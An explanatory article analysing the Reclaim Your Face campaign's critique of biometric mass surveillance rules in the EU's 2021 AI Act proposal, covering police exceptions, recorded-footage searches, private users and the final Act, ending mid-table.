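# Reclaim Your Face's critique of the biometric rules in the EU's April 2021 AI Act proposal

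## The 2021 proposal and the campaign's first response

Reclaim Your Face is a European civil society campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, its term for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics on people in public spaces. Biometric data describe a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprint or way of walking, in enough detail for a computer to recognise them. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, published its proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act, COM(2021) 206. Article 5 of the proposal banned police from using biometrics to identify people live and at a distance in public places, with three exceptions. The same day, the campaign called this a step in the right direction but said it left a wide range of biometric mass surveillance lawful.

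The argument continued until the EU adopted the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Much of the argument was about definitions, because the ban applied only to systems that met every one of its terms.

### The campaign and its petition

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinates the campaign. The coalition says it began in October 2020, and twelve groups from the network launched it publicly on 12 November. EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) cited systems already in place or on order. The Italian city of Como had tested facial recognition for months without a clear legal basis. Belgrade was getting street cameras with facial recognition software, and the Greek police had signed a contract for devices to identify people during stops. By April 2021 the coalition had 60 member groups.

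On 1 April 2021, EDRi, Access Now and 50 other organisations signed a letter to Commissioner Didier Reynders explaining why they wanted a new ban when EU law already restricted biometric mass surveillance. The letter, *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), said that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of biometric data, but that companies and public bodies get round it by claiming that people have consented. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, lets police process biometric data where it is strictly necessary and where EU or national law provides for it. The signatories thought governments applied that test badly. They also complained of having to fight one installation at a time. After a legal challenge forced Como to switch off its system, for example, Turin rolled out the same use. They therefore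 asked for a ban without exceptions.

The campaign's main public tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition that asks the Commission to propose a law. It needs one million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. The Commission registered this one on 7 January 2021, and the campaign opened it for signature on 17 February, as EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021) announced. The petition had about 43,500 signatures by 1 April 2021 and 71,000 by May 2022. Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the final count as 78,092, less than 8% of the threshold.

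Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), published on 1 August, the day the initiative closed, attributes the low number of signatures partly to principle. According to the post, only six initiatives had ever reached a million signatures, and all six had used targeted advertising on social media, which a privacy campaign would not do. The post also quotes an unnamed insider at an EU advisory committee who called the initiative the "most politically powerful ECI ever", but this is thin evidence of influence. The European Parliament's vote of June 2023 is better evidence that the campaign's position had found support, though it cannot show how much of that support the petition won.

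### Identification, verification and categorisation

The proposal treated biometric systems differently according to what they do with a body or a face.

Identification means finding out who someone is. A shop's camera does this when it searches for each customer's face among photographs of known shoplifters. Verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the one face its owner stored. Categorisation means sorting people into groups, with or without knowing their names. For example, an advertising screen might guess a passer-by's age and sex to choose which advert to show.

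The proposal defined remote biometric identification (RBI) as identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Real-time RBI does this without significant delay. All other RBI is "post" RBI, such as running facial recognition on recorded footage.

The Commission official Kilian Gross (2021), in *AI Act proposal*, a slide presentation to national delegates that September, set out four tiers:

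| Treatment in the 2021 proposal | Systems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | Real-time RBI for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces | Police may not use it, unless one of three exceptions applies |
| High-risk rules | All RBI, real-time and post | An outside body must assess the system before it goes on the market |
| Transparency duties | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | The user must inform the people exposed to it |
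| No restrictions | Verification, and identification within a closed group or controlled setting | Only data protection law applies |

The tiers could overlap. A live facial recognition system that police used under one of the exceptions still had to meet the high-risk rules. For such systems, the European Commission's *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, another set of slides, mentions a log of every period of use, a record of the database searched, and confirmation of each match by two experts. The transparency tier required much less, and it did not require police to tell anyone when they used biometric categorisation.

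### The wording of the ban

Article 5(1)(d) prohibited "the use of 'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces" for law enforcement. It lifted the prohibition "in as far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of three objectives: in short, finding victims of crime, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects in serious cases. Gross told the delegates that the ban applied only if all five of its elements were present.

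1. The purpose must be law enforcement. Gross glossed this as preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, and excluded national security and other police work. The definition did reach beyond the police themselves, to any body that a member state entrusts with police powers.
2. The system must identify people, which Gross described as picking one individual out of a group of many. Verification is outside the ban.
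3. The identification must be remote. Gross's test was whether the system works at a distance in an uncontrolled environment. The legal definition added that the operator does not know beforehand whether the person will be there. The Commission accordingly treated automated border gates and identity checks at police stations as outside the AI rules.
4. It must happen in real time, meaning that the system captures the data, compares them and identifies the person "without a significant delay". Short delays still counted as real time, so that police could not escape the ban by waiting a moment before running the search.
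5. It must take place in a publicly accessible space. This covered any physical place open to the public, whoever owned it and whatever the conditions of entry, so that shopping malls, banks, stadiums and public transport all counted.

Gross's example of a banned use was cameras in a town square capturing every face and checking it live against a police database. The ban did not apply if any one of these elements was missing. A police search of old footage was not in real time, and a football club scanning faces at its gate was not law enforcement, so both fell under the high-risk rules.

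Article 5 also banned harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. Unlike the biometric ban, these three bans had no exceptions and covered selling a system and putting it into service as well as using it. Because the biometric ban covered only use, a company could still sell live facial recognition in the EU if it met the high-risk rules, and a police force could buy it. The exceptions depended on this, since police could hardly use a system in a kidnapping case if nobody were allowed to supply it.

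Enforcement was also weaker than it appeared. Companies that broke an Article 5 ban would have faced fines of up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, but each member state could decide whether to fine public authorities, and by how much. Because the biometric ban applied to law enforcement authorities, any fine for breaking it would in most cases have depended on national rules. The proposal also gave people whom police had scanned unlawfully no explicit right to complain, though Gross thought they could rely on the prohibition directly in court.

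### The statement of 21 April 2021

Reclaim Your Face published its reaction, *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation*, within hours of the proposal. The campaign was relieved that the Commission had accepted its central point, writing that biometric systems may "affect the private life of a large part of the population" and create a feeling of constant surveillance. It took this as a sign that its arguments had influenced the Commission.

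Reclaim Your Face made five criticisms of the proposal. First, its vague wording and poorly defined concepts left the authorities too much discretion and repeated the faults of data protection law. Second, the ban on real-time biometric identification applied only to law enforcement, not to other public authorities or private companies. Third, the exceptions were too many and too broad. Fourth, the ban did not cover searches after the event, so police could still run them, for example with Clearview AI's face databases. Fifth, the proposal allowed all other biometric identification, as well as biometric categorisation, which the campaign described as often pseudo-scientific and highly discriminatory.

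At least one government shared the complaint about vagueness. In its written comments on the draft, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Italy asked for a clearer definition of real-time RBI and asked whether national or European case law would determine what counts as a publicly accessible space. The draft's definitions are indeed unclear, since they give no figure for how long a "significant delay" is or how far away "at a distance" begins.

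The campaign was right that the ban did not cover other kinds of identification and categorisation, but it worded the complaint loosely, because leaving a use out of a ban does not authorise it. Gross noted that existing data protection rules would continue to apply. This would not have reassured the campaigners, who had argued three weeks earlier that those rules were failing.

The campaign's most ambitious charge was that the proposal contradicted itself by permitting forms of biometric mass surveillance that it had acknowledged were incompatible with fundamental rights. The strength of this charge depends on the permitted use. The passage the campaign quoted concerns real-time identification by police, which the Commission singled out because of the constant feeling of being watched and the immediacy of the consequences. The charge has real force against the exceptions to the ban. Cameras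 used to find one suspect in a railway station also scan everyone else there, and this is the same intrusion that the Commission gave as its reason for the ban. The Commission's defence was that a few aims are important enough to outweigh the intrusion, a judgement of proportionality that can be disputed but is not a contradiction. For recorded footage and private users, the charge also depends on the premise that these uses are just as intrusive. The campaign called the practices of private and other public users "equally invasive and dangerous", but gave no argument for this in the statement.

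EDRi issued its own, broader statement on the same day. In *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), EDRi's policy lead Sarah Chander objected that the whole regulation left too much to self-regulation by companies that profit from AI. That criticism applies less to RBI than to most high-risk systems, because the Commission planned to have an outside body assess RBI systems.

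EDRi published a longer legal analysis in August 2021, and in May 2022 EDRi, Access Now and other groups jointly published papers with proposed amendments. That same month Reclaim Your Face sent members of the European Parliament an open letter signed by 53 organisations and summed up its position in five demands: extend the ban to all public and private actors, cover both real-time and post RBI in publicly accessible spaces, delete the exceptions, stop discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation, and properly address the risks of emotion recognition. The campaign's five complaints of April 2021 had included vagueness, which the new list omitted, and had not mentioned emotion recognition. The demand on emotion recognition was much milder than the other four.

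### From proposal to law

A Commission proposal becomes law only when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. Parliament showed early support for the campaign's position. In the week before the proposal appeared, 62 of its members responded to a leaked draft by calling for a ban on all biometric mass surveillance, according to EDRi's *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021). In October 2021, Parliament adopted a non-binding report calling for such a ban. After the open letter of May 2022, Dragos Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, announced that he would propose amendments for a more comprehensive ban on RBI.

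The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and kept the ban limited to real-time use by police. It also wanted to exempt national security from the entire Act, which AlgorithmWatch objected to in *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*. The Council did refine the definitions of remote biometric identification (RBI) and real-time RBI to clarify which situations the ban covered, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law.

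Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Pingen's article *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* reports that Parliament wanted to prohibit real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces. It also wanted to prohibit post RBI, except where a court authorised police to use it in prosecuting serious crime. Parliament also voted to ban biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, emotion recognition in four settings, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. These bans came close to the campaign's demands and were Parliament's opening position in negotiations with the Council.

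The two sides compromised, and the final Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. An amending law of May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, which were to govern the RBI that the ban did not cover. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for the category that includes RBI will apply from 2 December 2027.

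## The police exceptions and the demand to delete them

The 2021 proposal let police use real-time RBI in public places where this was "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives:

1. "the targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children";
2. the prevention of "a specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
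3. the "detection, localisation, identification or prosecution" of a perpetrator or suspect of a crime on the European Arrest Warrant list, if the maximum sentence in that country was at least three years.

Member states use the European Arrest Warrant to hand suspects over to each other, and its list covers 32 categories of offence.

Articles 5(2) to 5(4) added safeguards. Police had to weigh the harm of not using the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned, and limit each use in time, place and the persons covered. A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance, and could do so only if satisfied by "objective evidence or clear indications" that the use was necessary and proportionate. In a "duly justified situation of urgency", police could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use.

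The exceptions would have applied only in member states that passed a law allowing them. That law would have had to set out the procedure, the objectives the state accepted and the offences covered.

### Searches that scan everyone

In its April 2021 statement, Reclaim Your Face said the exceptions were too many and too broad but did not discuss them individually. The EDRi network made the detailed case in its analysis of 3 August 2021, *European Commission adoption consultation*.

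EDRi's most basic objection was to the word "targeted". A camera system cannot pick out one missing child without measuring every face that passes, so EDRi considered remote biometric identification (RBI) indiscriminate by definition, whoever the police are looking for.

Reclaim Your Face cited an opinion that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had issued five days before the proposal appeared. The Italian interior ministry wanted to use SARI Real Time, a mobile system that compares the faces in front of its cameras with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people and alerts officers to a match. The Garante's statement of 16 April 2021, *Riconoscimento facciale*, explains why it refused to approve the system. The ministry had promised to delete the images immediately, but the Garante replied that the system would still process the biometric data of everyone present, including people at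 political demonstrations who were of no interest to the police. It saw this as a shift from watching certain individuals to possibly watching everyone.

The Garante's opinion supports EDRi's description of the technology, but it is weaker support for a total ban. The Garante also objected that no law authorised the system, and it described what an adequate law would settle: when police may use the system, who may go on the watchlist, what happens after a false match, and whether the system works properly for ethnic minorities. That list suggests the Garante thought an adequate law was possible.

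In the proposal, "targeted" described only the person the police were looking for, though they would also scan bystanders during the search. Article 5(2) acknowledged these bystanders by mentioning the rights of "all persons concerned", but the EU's data protection authorities complained in a joint opinion that the reasoning still overlooked them. The disagreement is therefore about whether finding one person can justify scanning thousands of others, and rewording the exceptions would not settle it.

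### Which victims and which crimes

EDRi's objection to the exception for victims was weaker. It argued that "potential victims of crime" required only the potential of a crime, which police could misuse to justify "perpetual and untargeted use". This reading leaves out the word "specific", which meant that police would have needed particular people to look for and could not have left the cameras running in case somebody became a victim. The real gap was that the exception set no minimum seriousness for the crime. Police could have asked to search for the possible victim of a minor fraud, subject only to the general tests of necessity and proportionality.

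On suspects, EDRi correctly pointed out that the arrest warrant list includes non-violent crimes such as counterfeiting currency, forging administrative documents and trafficking endangered plants. It did not mention the three-year condition, but that condition would have excluded less than it seems to, because it concerned the maximum sentence for an offence rather than the sentence a particular suspect would probably receive. A small forgery would have qualified if the worst forgeries carried three years. The proposal allowed governments to choose a shorter list of offences in national law but did not require it.

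### Authorisation and urgency

EDRi's criticism of the authorisation procedure relied on Nóra Ni Loideain, director of the Information Law and Policy Centre at the University of London, who compared the proposal with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Her benchmark was *La Quadrature du Net*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the real-time collection of phone location data. The Court allowed this only for people whom the authorities had a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism. A court or independent body also had to review the request beforehand and limit the collection to what was strictly necessary. Ni Loideain argued that live facial recognition is a comparable intrusion because it too gathers highly sensitive data in real time.

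She thought the proposal fell short of this standard in three ways. Searching for potential victims was a much vaguer purpose than preventing terrorism. The authorising body could accept "clear indications" instead of objective evidence, and only had to find the use necessary, although Article 5(1)(d) required it to be "strictly necessary". The proposal also required that body to consider the harm "caused in the absence of the use of the system", which put pressure on it to agree and in effect reversed the burden of proof.

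The point about evidence is the strongest of these. The word "or" made "clear indications" sufficient on their own, and EDRi added that these would come from the police force that wanted to use the system. The mismatch between "necessary" and "strictly necessary" looks more like careless drafting. A court could have fixed it by applying the stricter test to every use. The claim about the burden of proof seems overstated. Anyone judging proportionality has to ask what harm a refusal would cause, and the authority could approve a use only if the police had convinced it that the use was justified.

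The judgment makes the exceptions legally doubtful but does not settle whether they are lawful. Ni Loideain's comparison with phone data could be extended to argue that, if live collection is acceptable only for suspects, live facial recognition is unacceptable because it cannot be confined to suspects. But phone location data show where a person goes over time, whereas a camera system can discard an unmatched face within moments.

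EDRi and its own expert, Ni Loideain, disagreed about urgency. EDRi feared that governments would interpret "urgency" so loosely that the Act might not prevent any police use of real-time RBI. Ni Loideain considered prior authorisation combined with an urgency procedure to be in line with EU law and the case law on secret surveillance. She was right that such procedures are normal, and the proposal postponed authorisation rather than abolishing it. But it set no deadline for the request and did not say what would happen to the data if authorisation was refused. A police force could therefore have scanned a crowd for a day, applied afterwards, and lost little if it was refused.

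### False matches

EDRi also argued that biometric identification "can never and will never" be conclusive, and referred to the base rate fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a system with a low false alarm rate must usually be right when it reports a match. If very few of the people it scans are wanted, most of its matches can still be wrong.

Suppose 50,000 people walk through a station and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system recognises 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

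- True matches: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False matches: 49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50
- Share of matches that are correct: 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

About five in six alerts would point to the wrong person, even though the system handles 99.9% of innocent passers-by correctly. If only one person on the watchlist came through the station that day, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be correct.

EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) states that police trials of live facial recognition in London were accurate only about 19% of the time. If this means that about 19% of matches were correct, it is close to the 15% in the example. But the figure comes from early pilots and is a poor guide to newer systems. With a false alarm rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower than in the example, a system at the same station would produce 9 true matches and on average half a false one, so about 95% of matches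 would be correct.

The base-rate argument therefore depends on the system and the setting, and better software can defeat it. EDRi also makes a stronger claim, that a match can never be good enough for a court. It relies on a 2019 Dutch case in which a court acquitted a defendant because a facial recognition match did not meet the burden of proof, but one acquittal cannot show that no match will ever meet it. Also, police looking for a fugitive need only a reason to stop someone and check their identity, which is a lower standard than proof of guilt.

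Most of the campaign's case would still apply if the systems made no errors. A perfect system would still scan everyone, and it might deter people from joining a demonstration more than an unreliable one, since they could be sure of being recognised. Greater accuracy also would not shorten the list of offences or make the authorising body more independent.

### The case for limited use

Gross gave the national delegates an example of each exception. In the first, someone has kidnapped a child, and the police use real-time RBI to find the child quickly. In the second, there are credible indications of a terrorist attack at a football match, so the police switch on RBI at strategic points some hours beforehand. In the third, a wanted murderer is believed to be on the train from Madrid to Barcelona, and the police switch on RBI at the station for a limited time.

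These cases are persuasive, and forbidding them would be a drawback of a ban without exceptions. They are also the easiest to justify, because each involves a grave crime and two have an obvious place and time, whereas the proposal would have allowed the same methods against a suspected forger. The stadium example has another problem, because police can recognise "possible perpetrators" only if they have already decided whose faces to put on the list.

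Asress Gikay, a lecturer in law at Brunel University London, defended the exceptions more fully in *Should the EU Ban the Real-Time Use of Remote Biometric Identification Systems* (2022). He accepted that the technology makes mistakes, can discriminate and may normalise surveillance, but thought the proposal already met the requirements human rights law sets for any interference with a right. In his view, it named specific purposes, made the police justify each use, and gave the decision to a court or similar body. His reading of the burden of proof is the opposite of Ni Loideain's and fits the text better. His claim that the purposes were specific is less convincing, because the proposal described victims so loosely.

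Gikay also argued that society is inconsistent if it tolerates surveillance by large technology companies but fears limited police use. This criticism does not apply to EDRi, which opposes both. Police use also carries a risk that targeted advertising does not, because police can arrest people.

His remaining argument was that the exceptions would change little, because cameras are already everywhere. Germany had an estimated 5.2 million in 2021, most of them facing publicly accessible spaces. EDRi also argued from equipment already in place, but drew the opposite conclusion. Since police could still buy the software and keep it ready, EDRi expected governments to look for more ways to use what they had paid for. That prediction about government behaviour cannot be confirmed from the text of the proposal, but the Commission's own example supports EDRi's argument. Police can find a kidnapped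 child quickly only if the system is in place before the kidnapping, and ordinary cameras do not identify the people they record.

### From Parliament's full ban to Article 5(1)(h)

In August 2021, EDRi demanded that the EU prohibit all RBI in publicly accessible spaces "without exceptions", and the open letter of May 2022 again asked for the exceptions to be deleted. The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 contained no police exceptions for real-time RBI.

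The member states' governments wanted to keep the exceptions. During the negotiations, Parliament considered accepting limited real-time use in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that the provisional deal of December 2023, which took three days to negotiate, dropped the full ban. Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act keeps all three exceptions but words them differently, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out.

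| | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Specific potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
| Threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | Same for life and safety; for terrorism, a threat that is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" |
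| Suspects | Offences on the European Arrest Warrant list with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Offences in Annex II with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent cases | Police ask during or after use, with no deadline | Police ask within 24 hours |

Several of these changes address EDRi's complaints. The exception for victims now names the crimes. Annex II's 16 entries leave out currency counterfeiting and document forgery, but include environmental crime and drug trafficking. Police may skip prior authorisation only where obtaining it is "effectively and objectively impossible". They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and have two trained people confirm a match before acting on it. Outside terrorism cases, they may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual.

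Other changes favoured the campaign less clearly or not at all. The 2021 wording on terrorism could be read as requiring an "imminent" threat, and "foreseeable" is a looser test. The phrase "objective evidence or clear indications" remained. The exceptions also still involved scanning everyone present, which no version of them could have avoided.

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), by the legal scholars Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas, adds two criticisms. A "targeted" person need not be a suspect, so police trying to prevent an attack could search for people they are not formally investigating. Member states also define offences such as rape differently, so the same search could be legal in one and illegal in another.

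In its 2024 guide, EDRi described the final Act as "a potentially dystopian step towards legalising live public facial recognition". No EU country had explicitly allowed the practice before. As in the proposal, police cannot use an exception until their country has legislated for it, and a member state may choose to allow no exceptions. EDRi therefore moved its campaign to the member states, and it reported signs of support for stricter rules in Austria and Germany.

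### Italy's decree of August 2026

Italy has chosen to use the exceptions. In 2021 it said nothing about them in the written comments that the Council of the EU circulated. On 4 August 2026 its government approved a decree permitting real-time RBI. The decree followed weeks of argument within the governing coalition and, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026), a warning from the EU.

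Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) describes the main rules of Italy's facial recognition decree, based on a deputy minister's statements and press reports because the government had not yet published the text. Article 8 covers two of the exceptions: preventing a specific, serious threat, and finding missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police must build a separate database for each purpose from their own archives or lawfully obtained images, and delete it when the authorisation expires. This meets part of what the Garante asked for in 2021, when it found that SARI had no legal basis.

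The draft decree put the remaining exception, for suspects, in a new article of the code of criminal procedure. The article covered the offences in Annex II, and a judge would authorise the use of biometric identification under it. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell'ambito del parere sull'A.G. n. 418* (2026), a submission by the Italian rights coalition Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, asked parliament to remove drug trafficking from the article because its inclusion was disproportionate.

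For the two exceptions in Article 8, a public prosecutor decides instead. Il Post notes that this is controversial because in other parts of Italian criminal procedure a neutral judge gives such permissions. In urgent cases, the police can begin after telling the prosecutor orally. They then have 24 hours to request authorisation, and the prosecutor has another 24 to answer. Police could therefore scan a public place for up to two days before anyone outside the force had approved it, long enough to cover a whole demonstration or football match. If the prosecutor refuses, the police must stop and delete the data.

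The draft decree limited each authorisation to 15 days but let prosecutors renew it for further 15-day periods while the grounds persisted. The coalition objected that the decree set no maximum number of renewals.

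## What the ban left out: recorded footage, other users and online spaces

Police needed an exception to the ban only for live identification. The 2021 proposal did not prohibit them from filming a crowd and running the same search the next day, nor did it require a judge's permission to do so. The ban also did not cover private companies, public bodies outside law enforcement, anything online, or the sale of the technology.

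### Live and recorded footage

The Commission explained the difference between real-time and post RBI in the proposal's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles of an EU law. Under these recitals, material for post RBI includes pictures from private devices as well as CCTV recordings (reprinted in European Parliament, 2024).

The Commission considered live use more dangerous because of "the immediacy of the impact" and the "limited opportunities for further checks or corrections". A live alert can send officers towards someone within seconds, so a false match can lead to a wrongful stop. Investigators with a recording can look at the images again and seek other evidence before they approach anyone.

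In its August 2021 analysis, EDRi called the distinction between real-time and post remote biometric identification (RBI) "fundamentally arbitrary" and said that delay makes no difference to people's rights. It said post RBI can be more invasive because police can pool footage from many places and dates. A live camera reveals that someone is in a square now, whereas a search through a year of recordings can reveal which meetings they attended and whom they met. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) gave journalists and people seeking reproductive healthcare as examples of people this could affect.

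The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, was more cautious. In its draft guidelines for police, it described later use as "not per se safer" and called for case-by-case assessment. Access Now (2022) quoted the guidelines with approval.

Delay reduces the risk of acting on a false match but does not prevent tracking. EDRi's claim that delay makes no difference is too strong, because some searches of recorded images are narrow. Kuhlmann's *Government Use of Facial Recognition Technologies under European Law* describes the typical police use in the EU as matching a suspect's photograph, perhaps a still from CCTV, against a database of known people. That search need involve only one face from the scene, while a live camera scans every passer-by. But Kuhlmann also reports that police increasingly use the software to search large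 amounts of video for a particular person. EDRi's argument is strong for these video searches, which the proposal treated the same way as matching a single photograph.

### Hamburg and Budapest

Gross told the national delegates that the ban would not cover the analysis of "selected video footage" to identify offenders, "for example after the G20 summit in Hamburg", where riots broke out in July 2017. The Commission's reasoning partly fits this case, since the violence was serious and investigators had months to check each match.

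But "selected" understates what the Hamburg police did. They combined their own recordings with footage from public transport, the media and members of the public. Their software then created a numerical description, or template, of every face it detected, including those of peaceful demonstrators and passers-by. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, found no legal basis for this and ordered the police to delete the templates in December 2018. An administrative court overturned the order in October 2019, and the police deleted the database in 2020.

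Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that the EDPB, in its final guidelines, assessed a hypothetical riot investigation and concluded that facial recognition would interfere disproportionately with people's rights. The guidelines do not overrule a court, but they make Hamburg a poor example of an uncontroversial use.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let police ban Pride marches on child protection grounds and use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. The fine would be the same whether police searched the footage that afternoon or a month later, which supports EDRi's view that delay does not remove the deterrent effect. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not fine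 participants. The turnout shows that the threat did not deter everyone, but it doesn't show how many people stayed at home because of it.

### Private users and other public bodies

Gross's other example of a use outside the ban came from the Danish football club Brøndby IF. Since July 2019, the club has used live facial recognition outside its stadium to spot people banned from its matches before they reach the entrance. To get approval from the Danish data protection authority, it accepted several safeguards, such as keeping the system off the internet.

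The Commission limited the ban to law enforcement because existing rules were weakest there. Article 9 of the GDPR contains a prohibition with limited exceptions, but it does not cover police work, which falls under the more permissive Law Enforcement Directive.

In reply, the campaigners repeated their complaint that the GDPR had failed in practice. EDRi's joint paper of May 2022, *Prohibit all Remote Biometric Identification (RBI) in publicly accessible spaces*, said that the law's "widely abused" provisions had left regulators struggling to stop such systems. EDRi also argued in 2023 that nobody can freely consent to a scan in a place they have to pass through.

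EDRi was right that the GDPR leaves room for private companies to use live facial recognition. Whether a system is allowed depends on which exception the company relies on, on national law and on the regulator. Brøndby asked its regulator first and obtained permission, whereas Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning shoppers to find people subject to restraining orders. Brøndby is therefore not an example of abuse, and the objection to its system has to be that the law should not allow the exception at all.

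Under recital 23, even a police authority that used real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) for a purpose other than law enforcement fell outside the ban and needed no authorisation under it.

### Online spaces and Clearview AI

The recitals excluded online spaces because "they are not physical spaces", which restates the limit without justifying it. EDRi objected that the COVID-19 pandemic had moved much of people's lives online. Its main concern was Clearview AI, an American company that has copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and sells police forces a tool to search them for a face.

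Treating the internet as a public space would not by itself have stopped Clearview, because the ban concerned live identification. Clearview collects its pictures in advance, and police normally search them with an existing image. A rule against Clearview has to address the collection of the photographs or the police's use of the database. EDRi asked for rules on both in August 2021.

Existing law already restricted the practice. According to the guidelines that Access Now quoted, publishing a photograph does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. The EDPB also thought that a police database built by mass scraping would fail the strict necessity test. The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, disputed that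 the GDPR applied to it.

These cases support the campaign's complaint that enforcement was failing. They are also a reason to expect less from a new ban, since regulators would find it just as hard to enforce against a company outside the EU.

### Sale and export

The ban covered only use, and the proposal applied only to AI that companies put on the EU market or that someone used in the EU. EDRi pointed out that a company could therefore develop live facial recognition in Europe for a purpose the EU had banned and sell it to a foreign government. It said this contradicted EU values.

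The need to supply police under the exceptions may explain sales within the EU, but it does not justify sales to countries that place no limits on how police use the technology.

### The meaning of "remote"

The definition of remote biometric identification (RBI) applied only if the operator had no "prior knowledge" of whether the person would be present and identifiable. The clause may have been meant for controlled settings such as border gates, where travellers present themselves. EDRi called it illogical because an operator's knowledge about one person does not change how the camera affects everyone else.

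In Gross's example of the wanted murderer on the train to Barcelona, the clause could be read as taking the system outside the definition if the police had known for certain that the suspect was on board. On that reading, every other passenger would also have lost the protection.

The May 2022 paper proposed a different test, under which identification is remote if the system works from far enough away that the person may not notice and that it may capture other people too. EDRi's 2023 guide applied this test to an airport. A passenger who registers a photograph at home and then uses a kiosk that scans only them is not subject to remote identification. If ceiling cameras scan for anyone who has not registered, everyone in the building is subject to it. This test is better than the Commission's because it depends on whom the system scans. It sets no distance, but EDRi argued that no single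 distance could separate the two cases.

### The Joint Opinion and the May 2022 amendments

The EU's own data protection regulators raised similar objections. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, published their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* on 18 June 2021, two months after the proposal. They found it unclear what counted as a "significant delay" before identification and why a delay should reduce the harm, given that a system can identify thousands of people in a few hours. They wrote that identifying people after a political protest would probably have "a significant chilling effect" on freedom of assembly. They considered the use of these systems for private security an equal threat to privacy. They also warned that there would almost always be enough suspects to justify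 using the systems continuously.

The EDPB and EDPS therefore called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context", and for a ban on large-scale remote identification online. EDRi adopted the first demand word for word in August. The EDPB has since accepted some narrower uses under existing law. For example, its police guidelines treat identifying abducted children as compatible with EU law.

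The May 2022 paper proposed amendments based on these criticisms. They would have prohibited any actor from using real-time or post RBI in publicly accessible spaces, including online ones. They would also have banned the sale of products intended for that use and corrected the definition. One new paragraph would have stopped police from using services such as Clearview. Another would have required users of biometric databases to follow data protection principles by collecting no more data than necessary and not reusing it for unrelated purposes.

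EDRi's 2023 guide suggested wording that would have prohibited the sale of remote biometric identification (RBI) systems "that are or may be used in publicly-accessible spaces" and defined RBI by what a system is "capable of" instead of by its purpose. Two new paragraphs would have banned police use of private biometric databases and the building of such databases through "untargeted or generalised scraping".

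The industry association Eurosmart had already objected to similar changes. Its *Position paper on proposed amendments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) opposed extending the definition to systems merely capable of remote identification, and to services that people had agreed to use. The objection has force against the 2023 wording because much ordinary face-matching software "may be used" on a street camera feed, so the ban could have covered products sold for other purposes. The May 2022 version mostly avoided this problem by referring to intended use.

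### Parliament's version and the final Act

By September 2022, 24 members of Parliament, representing 158 in all, had demanded a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022). The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 met several of the demands, but the final Act met fewer.

| Demand | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
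|---|---|---|
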